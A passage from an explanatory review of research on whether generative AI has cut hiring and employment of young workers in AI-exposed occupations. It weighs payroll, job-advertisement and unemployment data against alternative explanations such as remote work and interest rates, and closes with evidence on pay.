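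The declines are also steeper where people use AI more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped American states by their residents' use of Claude relative to workforce size. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states with the heaviest use and by much less in those with the lightest. This is weak evidence that AI caused the declines, because heavy use of Claude may reflect a large number of technology firms in a state.

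### Automating and complementary use

If AI replaces young workers by doing their tasks, employment should fall most in occupations where people hand tasks over to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with the Anthropic Economic Index's data on how people use Claude. They related each occupation's employment growth jointly to the total amount of Claude use connected with the occupation, the share of that use that was automating, and the share that was complementary.

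An occupation one standard deviation above average on automating use of AI lost about 10 percent more of its workers aged 22 to 25 than an average occupation with the same complementary and total use. The extra loss was about 4 percent for workers aged 26 to 30 and too small to distinguish from zero for those over 30.

Complementary use shows no clear link with the employment of young workers. But among workers aged 41 to 49, one standard deviation more complementary use was associated with about 2.4 percent higher employment. The researchers regard this contrast as their most direct evidence on the mechanism, because high interest rates or remote work would not obviously hurt young people only in jobs where AI does the task.

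The result depends on Anthropic's classification of use, and the main estimate uses data from March 2025, well after the decline began. When the researchers repeated the analysis with three later releases, which include use by businesses through their own software, the loss among the youngest workers was 8 percent per standard deviation.

### Firms that adopted AI

A fall in employment in an exposed occupation does not show whether the firms using AI are the ones hiring fewer people. The payroll study's records cannot show this either, because ADP removes firms' identities from them. Hosseini and Lichtinger could identify firms in data from Revelio Labs, which collects LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements. They followed about 65 million workers at 281,111 American firms from 2015 to March 2025.

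The study counted a firm as having adopted generative AI if it had advertised for someone to build the technology into its work. A search for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model" found 603,152 matches among almost 200 million job advertisements, and a language model classified 131,845 of these as describing such a role. The 10,433 firms that had posted them made up less than 4 percent of the firms in the study but 16 percent of the jobs.

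The test seems to capture a real difference in generative AI use. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share of workers' LinkedIn job descriptions that mentioned generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms. But a firm that has not posted such an advertisement counts as a non-adopter even if its staff use chatbots, which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

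The researchers then compared the two groups using difference-in-differences. For example, if junior employment after 2022 fell by 5 percent at adopters and rose by 4 percent at other firms (invented figures), subtracting one change from the other would give a difference of 9 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of a weak economy that hurt all firms equally, as well as any permanent difference between the groups, such as the larger size of adopters.

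The method assumes that junior employment would have moved in parallel at adopters and other firms if nobody had adopted AI. Researchers can't observe that, but junior employment did move in parallel in the two groups from 2015 to the end of 2022. In early 2023 it began to fall at adopters relative to the other firms, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower.

Senior employment kept growing at firms that adopted AI, with no break when ChatGPT appeared. It had been growing faster at these firms than at non-adopters since 2015, so the comparison does not show what AI contributed. "Senior" here means everyone from associate level upwards, including people with only a few years of experience.

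Hosseini and Lichtinger repeated the comparison in several ways:

- They compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, and then compared that gap between adopters and non-adopters. This removes anything that affected a whole firm, such as losing a big client. Juniors again fell by about 9 percent relative to seniors.
- They compared junior jobs with high and low AI exposure. At adopters, employment in the exposed jobs fell by about 7 percent relative to the others. Senior employment in exposed occupations continued to rise.
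- They lined firms up by the date of their first advertisement for an AI role. Junior employment was 8 percent lower eight quarters after that date.

These tests agree, which makes a simple error less likely, but they all use the same measure of adoption. Adopters also differ from other firms in ways that may matter after 2022. They average 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms, and about half are in information or professional services, compared with about a fifth of other firms.

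Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that the decline was largest among juniors from middle-ranking universities and smaller among those from the most and least prestigious ones. Skill bias among graduates does not explain this pattern well. If AI replaced the least able graduates, and prestige is a rough guide to ability, the decline should have shrunk steadily as prestige rose.

The 9 percent gap between firms could exist without any fall in total junior employment, if every junior whom the adopters didn't hire found work at another firm. The measured gap would be close to the fall at adopters, because the other firms employ about seven times as many juniors and the extra recruits would raise their employment only slightly. Hosseini and Lichtinger warn that comparisons like theirs cannot give the effect on the whole economy.

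### Fewer hires, not more departures

A group of workers can shrink because employers hire fewer people or because more workers leave. For example, a firm with ten analysts might lose three each year and normally replace all three. If it replaces only one, it has eight analysts a year later without having laid anyone off. The two people it would otherwise have hired lose out, but they don't appear in layoff counts.

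Both studies find that the employment gap between young workers in more and less exposed jobs came mainly from differences in hiring. In the ADP data, hiring rates diverged after 2022, while the rate at which young workers leave their employers fell in both groups. That rate fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised it.

Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate that junior hiring at firms that adopted AI fell by about 4.0 people per firm per quarter after the start of 2023, relative to non-adopters. Junior departures fell by 1.1 people, which offset about a quarter of the drop in hiring. Promotions out of junior posts rose slightly, but too little to affect junior employment much.

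Junior hiring at firms that adopted AI fell by about four people a quarter. This has been described as about 80 percent of the earlier average of 5.06 junior hires, which overstates the decline because that average covers all firms, and adopters are about five times as large as the rest. Adopters hired about 30 people a quarter over the whole period, roughly half of them juniors, so the fall is closer to 25 percent of their usual junior hiring.

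This smaller figure also fits the main result. A firm that hires four fewer juniors and keeps 1.1 more each quarter ends up about 2.9 juniors short per quarter, or 17 after six quarters. That is about 8 percent of the roughly 225 juniors at the average adopter.

A 2026 study of unemployment insurance claims in California by Hyman and others, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers exposed to AI.

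Outside the United States, researchers have reported similar declines in the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in Britain, according to SIEPR.

### Job advertisements in Texas

Job advertisements show what employers want before they hire anyone. Dodini and Smith studied millions of Texas ads for the Dallas Fed in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*. They measured an occupation's exposure to AI as the share of its tasks that people use Claude to automate, which is nearly 5 percent for medical records technicians.

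They compared occupations within the same industry, so a slump in technology hiring, for example, could not by itself explain the result. When two occupations differed by 10 percentage points in this share, job advertisements for the more exposed one had fallen 5 percent further by the end of 2023 and about 8 percent further by early 2025. Results for the whole country were similar.

Ten points is a large difference on this scale, where the average is about 4 percent. The same estimate implies a difference of about 4 percent between a medical records technician and a worker with no automatable tasks.

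Among firms that advertised jobs throughout the period, those more exposed to AI had cut their advertisements by 8 to 9 percent by early 2026. This is about as much as the comparison of occupations suggests, so new firms that need fewer people do not seem to explain the decline. The more exposed firms also shifted their remaining advertisements towards jobs that AI does less of.

The effect on total hiring is small. Dodini and Smith calculate that exposure to AI reduced the total number of online job advertisements in Texas by about 1.8 percent in 2024 and 2.6 percent in 2025.

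These data do not record who gets the job, so they cannot show directly that young people lost out. Dodini and Smith infer it from the advertised experience requirements, since fewer than half of firms' typical advertisements ask for more than two years. Advertisements are also an imperfect guide to hiring because employers can post openings they never fill.

Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) put the gap in job advertisements between the most and least exposed occupations at 29 percent in September 2026, down from 40 percent in July. Either changes in hiring plans or noise in the data could explain a swing that large in two months, so a single month's figure is weak evidence of the trend.

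### The latest payroll figures

In July 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs was 3 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Richardson in *Canaries Dashboard*, ADP's summary of the monthly figures. It was the 34th consecutive month of year-over-year decline, starting in October 2023. Among workers aged 26 to 30, employment over the same period fell 2.1 percent in highly exposed jobs and rose 1.8 percent in the least exposed jobs.

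For the youngest workers, though, employment was flat over the year even in the least exposed jobs. Among women aged 22 to 25, employment in the least exposed fifth of jobs had shrunk by 3.6 percent in a year, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page, last updated on October 21. Growth in the less exposed jobs accounted for about half of the 19 percent shortfall, but the gap now seems to be widening because exposed jobs are disappearing while the others are flat.

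### How far the payroll sample represents the country

ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and workers in occupations exposed to AI, and underrepresents workers in shops and restaurants. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households.

In the ADP data, early-career employment grew 13 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, the gap was 2 points, which is within the margin of error.

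The sources' results are much closer for the industries that employ most of the office workers in this debate. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. The results differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the ADP data show a gap of 7 points, while in the survey exposed jobs grew 25 points more than the least exposed ones.

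Part of the disagreement may come from a change the Census Bureau made in 2024 to how it weights the survey answers. Without weights, the overall gap in the survey is nearly 5 points, still far short of 13. The evidence for a large fall is therefore good for young people in finance, consulting and technology, but much weaker for the young workforce as a whole.

### White-collar employment as a whole

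In the ADP sample, total employment rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there is no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

A 19 percent shortfall among young workers can have little effect on total employment because they are a small group. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of its sample in November 2022. If 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed fifths, as in the August study, that group was about 4 percent of all employees. A loss of 210 jobs for every 1,000 workers in the group reduces total employment by about 0.9 percent. In a sample of 4.6 million workers, that is roughly 40,000 jobs, which growth among older workers easily offsets.

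The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US were more pessimistic in November 2026, estimating that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend implies. This is consistent with the ADP figures because the two use different baselines. For example, an occupation that used to grow by 2 percent a year would have grown by about 7 percent since November 2022 on the old trend. If it has grown by only 4 percent, it is about 3 percent short of that trend even though it employs more people than before.

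The estimated number of missing white-collar jobs depends on the trend used for comparison. White-collar hiring could have slowed after 2022 without AI, and a different starting year could make the estimate larger or smaller. The estimate covers all white-collar work, while in the payroll study the shortfall is among the youngest white-collar workers. The ADP sample includes only firms that survived, so it may make employment look stronger than it was.

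The slowdown in hiring has not produced a clear jump in unemployment. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees, using government survey data for the summer of 2026. Young people who cannot get jobs in occupations exposed to AI may take other jobs, which would lower employment in the exposed occupations without raising unemployment.

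## Whether AI is the cause

No study has established how much of the shortfall in young people's jobs is due to AI. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom probably explain part of the early decline, but they do not easily explain why the gap was still widening in 2026. The effects of remote work and a weak market for young graduates are harder to separate from those of AI because they fall mostly on the same office jobs.

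Financial analysts' work is exposed to AI, but it also suits remote working, usually requires a degree, and is common in industries that expand when borrowing is cheap. If young analysts have lost out since 2022, any of these could be the reason. Researchers try to separate these explanations by comparing occupations that differ in AI exposure but are similar in one of the other respects.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this with their payroll data. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, from November 2022 to June 2026.

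| What the researchers hold constant | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote advertisements and college share together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

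The estimates in the last two rows are imprecise. Only the −9.1 is statistically different from zero, and only at the 10 percent level.

### Remote work

Juniors need supervision, which may take more of a senior colleague's time when the two are not in the same office. Juniors may also learn more slowly when working remotely, so the firm waits longer for a trained worker. Remote work could therefore make beginners less attractive to hire even if AI did not exist. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that researchers have attributed much of this effect to AI.

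The study uses 243 million new hires, mostly from LinkedIn résumés, and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Its measure of remote-work exposure is the share of an occupation's advertisements in 2021 and 2022 that offered remote or hybrid work. Its measure of AI exposure is the β score of Eloundou and colleagues. Across 683 occupations, the rankings on the two measures have a correlation of 0.77.

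Exposure to remote work and exposure to AI each predict a fall in juniors' share of new hires from 2023 when tested separately. For each standard deviation of exposure, the share fell by an extra 1.88 percentage points for remote work and 1.59 points for AI. When Lambert and Schindler included both measures together, the figure for remote work was 1.57 points and the figure for AI only 0.45. In many versions of the test, the AI effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

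Lambert and Schindler also compared employers that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 with others whose mix of occupations was similarly exposed to both AI and remote work. Juniors' share of later hires and advertisements fell by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more at the employers that had offered remote work. The researchers could not run the same test for AI because they had no comparable measure of its adoption.

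Timing is a weakness in this account. Remote work spread in 2020, but juniors' share of hires fell sharply only from late 2022. Lambert and Schindler suggest that employers took time to adapt, as emergency arrangements became permanent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the test on payroll data, using Lambert and Schindler's own remote-work measure. Holding it constant reduced the gap for young workers by only about 15 percent. AI exposure also still predicted a fall in young workers' share of new hires when they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could. The gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist, so remote work is unlikely to explain the losses there.

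The two teams also define "junior" differently. Lambert and Schindler count the two lowest of the seven levels that Revelio Labs assigns from a person's job title and work history. Brynjolfsson and colleagues go by age, so only they would count a 25-year-old with a senior title as junior. If employers kept recruiting 24-year-olds but gave them more senior titles, only Lambert and Schindler would find a decline. Lambert and Schindler also use data from what people post online, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll records. Neither team has shown which difference matters most.

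Hosseini and Lichtinger take their seniority levels from the same company as Lambert and Schindler but attribute the decline to AI, so the definition of "junior" can't fully explain the disagreement. Hosseini and Lichtinger compare juniors with seniors in the same firm, but this would not remove the effect of a shift to remote work that made juniors in particular less useful. That is a serious possibility because, according to research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

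### Interest rates and the hiring boom

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that the rate increases were the main reason employers stopped hiring young people for jobs exposed to AI. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. In 238 million American job advertisements, they found that demand for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year.

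They also doubt that firms could have replaced people so fast. Nearly half of the fall in young people's employment in software and customer service had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for companies that August. In late 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large American businesses told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI in the next six months to produce goods or services.

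A general hiring slowdown can look like a problem specific to young workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers of every age from 22 to 65 that neither hires nor dismisses anyone for a year. By the end it has no 22-year-olds, and its 25-year-olds have turned 26. The group aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 25 percent, while the older groups are as large as before.

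The same arithmetic could explain the growing payroll gap. Suppose the occupation recruits only 22-year-olds, and from November 2022 it hires 21 percent fewer than it otherwise would. Each year, another small intake replaces a full-sized one, so the group aged 22 to 25 would be 14 percent smaller than otherwise by July 2025 and 19 percent smaller by June 2026. The gaps in the payroll data for those months are 15 and 19 percent. The widening gap is therefore consistent with hiring that fell once and stayed low, and does not show that AI's effect has been growing.

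Interest rates had stopped rising and then come down by 2026, so something else must explain why hiring stayed low. The ageing effect can't explain why hiring fell more in exposed occupations than in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find this gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations that don't require a degree. Ageing should matter less in these comparisons, because employers recruit in more similar ways for jobs with more and less exposure.

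Iscenko and Curto Millet say AI-exposed occupations suffered more because they are concentrated in industries sensitive to interest rates. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. They suggested that Brynjolfsson and colleagues test this with existing estimates of how employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. Controlling for this sensitivity barely changed the result, and the most sensitive occupations include construction jobs, which have little AI exposure. But the estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may miss the effect of the 2022 rate increases on office work.

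Unemployment claims give more support to the interest-rate explanation. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) estimated the monthly risk that workers in each occupation and state were claiming unemployment insurance from 2015 to October 2025. The risk is normally 20 to 80 percent lower in AI-exposed occupations, but that gap began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some later quarters.

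Without interest rates in the model, risk for exposed occupations appeared to increase greatly after ChatGPT's release. The increase was no longer significant once the model allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to the Federal Reserve's rate. This weakens any study that only compares the years before and after ChatGPT. The result is less convincing evidence that interest rates were responsible, because the rate rose at about the same time as several other changes in office work.

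Hosseini and Lichtinger tested whether unexpected changes in monetary policy affected junior employment differently at firms that adopted AI than at other firms. They found no evidence of a difference, which fits earlier research showing that large firms tend to be less sensitive to interest rates.

In *You’re (not) Hired*, the Census Bureau working paper, Tucker found that industries highly exposed to AI were not especially sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Interest rates might still explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment by mid-2025, but Tucker found no sign that they could explain how quickly hiring fell in the most exposed industries.

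Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and job advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022. That year, a US tax change began requiring firms to spread the deduction for developers' salaries over five years, which may have discouraged hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the same result when they excluded computer occupations, and a slightly smaller gap when they excluded technology firms. The collapse of the technology boom therefore can't explain most of the shortfall.

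The evidence is mixed on whether employers cut junior posts more than senior ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertisements for junior and senior staff in exposed occupations fell at about the same pace, and that junior ones stabilised sooner. Frank and colleagues cite similar findings from the New York Fed. But Lambert and Schindler, using the same source of advertisements as Iscenko and Curto Millet, found that jobs open to people with three years' experience or less became relatively rarer in exposed occupations. They measured seniority by the years of experience an advertisement asked for, while Iscenko and Curto Millet used labels inferred from job titles and descriptions.

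The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, in which firms create few vacancies and fewer people change jobs. Newcomers need vacancies to find work, so they are hurt first. This helps explain why young people in general are struggling, but not why the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI has lasted so long.

### Education

The payroll gap shrinks by half after controlling for the share of an occupation's workers who have degrees, and by more than two-thirds among firms in the data since 2021. Whether this is evidence against AI as the cause depends on why occupations with many graduates did badly.

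Suppose employment falls by 20 percent among young analysts, nearly all of whom have degrees, and by 8 percent among young receptionists, most of whom do not. Both jobs are exposed to AI. Employment of young warehouse workers, who have no degrees and little exposure, does not change. The average fall in the two exposed jobs is 14 percent. If a researcher compares only receptionists and warehouse workers, the jobs that don't need a degree, the estimated effect of AI is 8 percent, and the extra loss among analysts counts as an effect of education.

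Controlling for college share gives the right answer if something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, hurt young graduates. College share is then a confounder, a separate cause that happens to be correlated with AI exposure. But if AI hurts graduates by replacing the codified knowledge that colleges teach, the control hides part of AI's effect.

These readings are hard to tell apart in the data because there are few low-exposure graduate jobs for comparison. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the education control as the two ends of a range.

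They also looked separately at occupations with many and few graduates. Where more than 70 percent of workers had degrees, young people's employment fell, and exposure to AI made little difference. Where fewer than 30 percent did, employment grew in the least exposed occupations and fell in the most exposed ones, and the difference extended to workers up to the age of 30. A slump confined to young graduates can't explain the pattern in the occupations with few graduates. The pattern in the occupations with many graduates is harder to explain by AI, because the AI explanation is mostly about analysts and other graduates.

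Frank and colleagues provide some evidence against the idea that AI has devalued what colleges teach. They used three million course syllabuses to estimate how closely each graduate's studies matched tasks that AI can do. Graduates whose courses matched more closely had shorter job searches after ChatGPT's release, but the difference was tiny. The syllabuses date from 2017 or earlier, and the sample leaves out anyone who had not found a job within three years. Students who choose such courses may also differ from others in ways that help them find work.

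Whether education is a channel or a confounder matters for skill-biased technological change because the theory usually defines skill by schooling. If education is the channel, AI is reducing demand for the workers that earlier technology favoured, at least at the start of their careers. If it is a confounder, young graduates are struggling mainly for other reasons, and AI accounts for at most a smaller gap of roughly 6 to 9 points that appears across education levels.

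### Trends before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues report that unemployment risk in AI-exposed occupations began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. If AI had caused the rise, the risk should have kept rising as more firms adopted the technology. It did rise after the release in some cases, such as computer occupations in California and Washington. But unemployment claims miss many new graduates, who often don't qualify for benefits because they have not yet held a job.

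Frank and colleagues followed 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to start in the 10% of jobs most exposed to AI, and the shortfall began months before ChatGPT was released. The class of 2022 was also under-represented in better-paid jobs of all kinds, which suggests that the job market was poor for new graduates in general.

Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who went into jobs exposed to AI seemed to have searched for longer than their classmates, the reverse of the usual pattern. This was an artefact, and the reversal disappeared when Frank and colleagues gave every class the same length of time to find work.

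The payroll data also show trends before ChatGPT. Office work held up well during the pandemic, and by mid-2020 young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, was about 13 points higher than in 2018 and 2019. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the first 13 points of the fall to the end of the pandemic boom, which was complete by about November 2022. The other 17 points took relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level.

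If the decline had been only a correction after the boom, it should have stopped when exposed jobs returned to their usual level. It continued, which is a good argument against the boom as a full explanation, but doesn't rule out a lasting change that began in the same period, such as remote work.

Hosseini and Lichtinger have a cleaner starting point, since junior employment at firms that later adopted AI moved in step with junior employment at other firms from 2015 to the end of 2022. Frank and colleagues object that junior employment in the same data was already flattening relative to senior employment by mid-2022. Both findings can be true, because Frank and colleagues compare juniors with seniors, while Hosseini and Lichtinger compare juniors at two groups of firms.

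In an experiment cited by Frank and colleagues, employers who saw evidence of what AI can do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but they didn't change their hiring plans. This gives some reason to doubt Hosseini and Lichtinger's suggestion that firms cut hiring early because they expected AI to take over the work. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that in Denmark, where researchers found no effect of AI on earnings or hours, a fall in early-career employment was also unrelated to employers' use of AI.

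Tucker's results partly support both sides. Some trends in young workers' employment, hiring and departures had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. But hiring of young workers to replace people who had left fell abruptly when ChatGPT came out, compared with replacement hiring of older workers in the same industries. A gradual decline since 2020 would not cause such a sudden drop, though other events in late 2022 might.

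### Payroll records and national data

The gap between 2022 and 2024 is 13 points in ADP's records but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey. Sampling error does not explain the difference, because the survey's margin of error runs from a 5.5-point shortfall in exposed occupations to a 1.1-point advantage. The survey gap was still about 2 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues limited the data to full-time civilian employees, the kind of worker in their payroll sample.

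ADP's clients may not be representative of all employers. If large firms stopped recruiting young analysts and small new firms hired them instead, ADP's data would show job losses even if there were none nationally. Americans have been starting businesses at a much higher rate than before the pandemic, so some of this has probably happened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar result when they included firms that joined or left ADP, but few of ADP's clients are very small firms. The other large government survey of households, the Current Population Survey, has too few young people in each occupation to settle the question.

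Tucker's data come from government records that match employees to employers, so they do not rely on one payroll company. The records show the number of young workers by industry and state. In the fifth of industry-state groups most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries was stable. Exposure was linked to falling employment in most sectors.

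The hiring rate in the most exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025, but the rate can recover even if employment doesn't, because it is the number of new recruits divided by the number of people employed. An industry that used to employ 100 young people and hire 20 a year, and now employs 90 and hires 18, has the same hiring rate but fewer jobs.

These records support the direction of the payroll result and suggest that the decline was not limited to ADP's clients. They do not include occupations, so a bank's tellers, programmers and security guards all count as equally exposed. The records can't show whether the losses fell on the jobs AI can do, and they don't explain why the household survey found so little.

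### Why unemployment has risen less

Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, which seems to contradict the payroll evidence. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They compared June, July and August with the same months of the previous four years, because graduates' unemployment is normally almost two percentage points higher in summer.

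The official unemployment rate leaves out people who have not looked for work in the past four weeks. Fairlie and Wu added graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't searching, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed." Including them makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this wider measure did not rise significantly in 2026 either, so the official rate is not missing a large increase among graduates who have stopped searching.

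Neither measure counts a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but is waiting tables. Suppose that out of 100 young graduates, 57 work in exposed occupations, 38 work elsewhere and 5 are unemployed. Exposed occupations then cut their young workforce by 19 percent, or 11 people. If nine of them find other jobs, one returns to university and one keeps looking, the unemployment rate rises only from 5 to about 6 percent. A survey with few young graduates could easily miss a change that small.

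Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the summers of 2022 to 2025, when hiring for exposed jobs was already weak for most of the period. Their test would therefore detect a sudden jump in 2026 more easily than damage that built up over several years. SIEPR reports that new graduates' unemployment reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before.

Unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* takes this as a sign that AI is probably not causing the weak job market, since these workers are much less likely to have jobs exposed to AI. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* finds that employment rates for young adults at every level of education have grown more slowly than those of other workers. But young workers could face both a general problem and an additional one in exposed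 occupations, and the payroll comparison measures only the additional one.

Unemployment can also move differently from employment when people enter or leave the labour force. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes nearly half of the rise in young people's unemployment in its region to changes in demand linked to AI. The share of young people there with a job still rose, because changes in participation offset the loss.

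Fairlie and Wu also tested whether unemployment in 2026 was related to an occupation's AI exposure or to how much remote work it offered. They found some evidence of a link with remote work.

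## What has happened to pay

Skill-biased technological change is a theory of wages, but most of the evidence on AI concerns jobs. If employers want fewer 23-year-old analysts, the analysts they still hire should earn less than they otherwise would. American payroll records show little sign of this in salaries. Data on newly filled positions suggest that pay is falling, mostly for juniors. A Danish study finds no effect on pay.

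### What the theories predict

The table shows what each theory predicts for three groups' pay relative to other workers', supposing that AI mainly affects office work.

| Theory | Young graduates | Experienced professionals | Workers without degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-skill model, AI helps graduates more | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Two-skill model, AI helps less skilled workers more | Falls | Falls | Rises |
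| Task model, AI takes over graduates' tasks | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Seniority-biased technological change | Falls | Rises | Unclear |

The two-skill predictions assume an elasticity of substitution above one between graduates and other workers. The expertise model isn't in the table because its prediction depends on which tasks AI takes over, and it allows pay to rise while employment falls. Davis applies this model to seniority in a Dallas Fed analysis, *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*. AI that takes over work based on textbook knowledge could lower beginners' pay, because that work is the expert part of their job, and raise veterans' pay, because it is the easy part of theirs. That would raise the experience premium and might leave the college premium unchanged.

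### Base pay in payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared inflation-adjusted annual base pay in the ADP payroll records they used to measure employment. Pay has followed much the same path in more and less exposed occupations at every age, even though young people's employment in the two groups has diverged by about 20 percentage points.

Average pay can rise when a firm hires fewer beginners, even if nobody gets a raise, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new recruits. Among those who stayed, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Young recruits' starting pay had no obvious link with exposure. Older recruits' starting pay rose slightly faster in exposed jobs, which is at most weak evidence that the experience premium is rising.

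Young software developers were an exception, because their pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' for a time after ChatGPT's release. This may be because firms stopped recruiting the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise the average pay of those who remained.

Base pay also leaves out bonuses, commissions, overtime and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. An analyst with a salary of $90,000 and a bonus of $30,000 loses an eighth of total pay if the firm halves the bonus, but the payroll study would record no change.

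### Pay growth across occupations

Davis reports that average weekly pay, not adjusted for inflation, rose by 7.5 percent across the United States after the autumn of 2022. It rose by 8.5 percent in the tenth of industries most exposed to AI and by 16.7 percent in computer systems design, where employment fell by 5 percent. But Davis found no relationship between AI exposure and pay growth across 205 occupations.

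Davis found a pattern after allowing the effect of exposure to vary with each occupation's experience premium, calculated from government estimates of entry-level and experienced pay. The median premium is 40 percent. It is under 10 percent for fast-food cooks and over 100 percent for lawyers and credit analysts.

| Occupation's experience premium | Change in yearly pay growth for one standard deviation more AI exposure |
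|---|---|
| Zero | −0.28 percentage points |
| 40 percent (the median) | −0.05 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| High (90th percentile) | +0.2 points |

These effects are small. Even the largest adds up to less than 1 percent of pay over three years.

Davis concludes that the return to experience is increasing in exposed occupations. The analysis doesn't show this directly, because it uses the size of each occupation's experience premium, not the change in it. Slower hiring of juniors could also produce the same pattern without changing anyone's pay. If beginners earn $50,000 and veterans $100,000, a fall in beginners' share of jobs from 50 to 45 percent raises average pay by 3.3 percent. If veterans earn only $55,000, the same fall raises it by 0.5 percent.

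A comparison of 205 occupations also can't separate the effect of AI from other differences between, say, law or finance and fast food. It is reasonable evidence that exposure to AI had no large effect on pay in general, but weak evidence about why some exposed occupations did better than others.

### Lower pay for new positions

The main evidence of falling pay comes from *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), which studies American industries that rely on office work, such as finance, information and professional services. It compares occupations more and less exposed to AI in the same industry or firm in the same year, and allows for differences in remote work. The table shows how much further pay fell in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure than in one at the 10th.

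| Measure of pay | Year | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly pay of all workers, government survey | 2024 | −6.7% |
| Median hourly pay of all workers, government survey | 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay in job advertisements | 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay, all new positions | 2026 | −10.8% |
| Starting pay, junior positions | 2026 | −7.5% |
| Starting pay, mid-level positions | 2026 | −3.2% |
| Starting pay, senior positions | 2026 | −1.8% (not significant) |

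These are relative falls, so pay in exposed jobs may still have grown. Employment in the government data did not fall detectably.

The seniority pattern matches the prediction of seniority-biased technological change. The junior and senior figures imply that the ratio of senior to junior starting pay rose by about 6 percent more in highly exposed jobs than in less exposed ones. Rank mattered more than age. Junior positions paid less to recruits of all ages, and the estimated fall was largest for those over 40. This may be one reason the payroll study, which groups workers by age, found so little.

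The size of the effect is uncertain. The overall fall in starting pay is larger than the fall at any of the three levels, so it probably also reflects a change in which positions firms fill or differences between the samples. Revelio Labs, which supplies the starting-pay data, estimates many of the figures from job titles, locations and other details. The job advertisements don't rely on these estimates, and they also show a fall.

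The government figures depend heavily on weighting some occupations more than others, to make the more and less exposed ones more comparable. Without the weighting, the average fall since 2022 is about 1.3 percent instead of 4.6 percent. The estimates have also changed between versions. In *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (2025), an earlier version that compared whole firms, starting pay fell almost as much for mid-level positions (5.9 percent) as for junior ones (6.3 percent).

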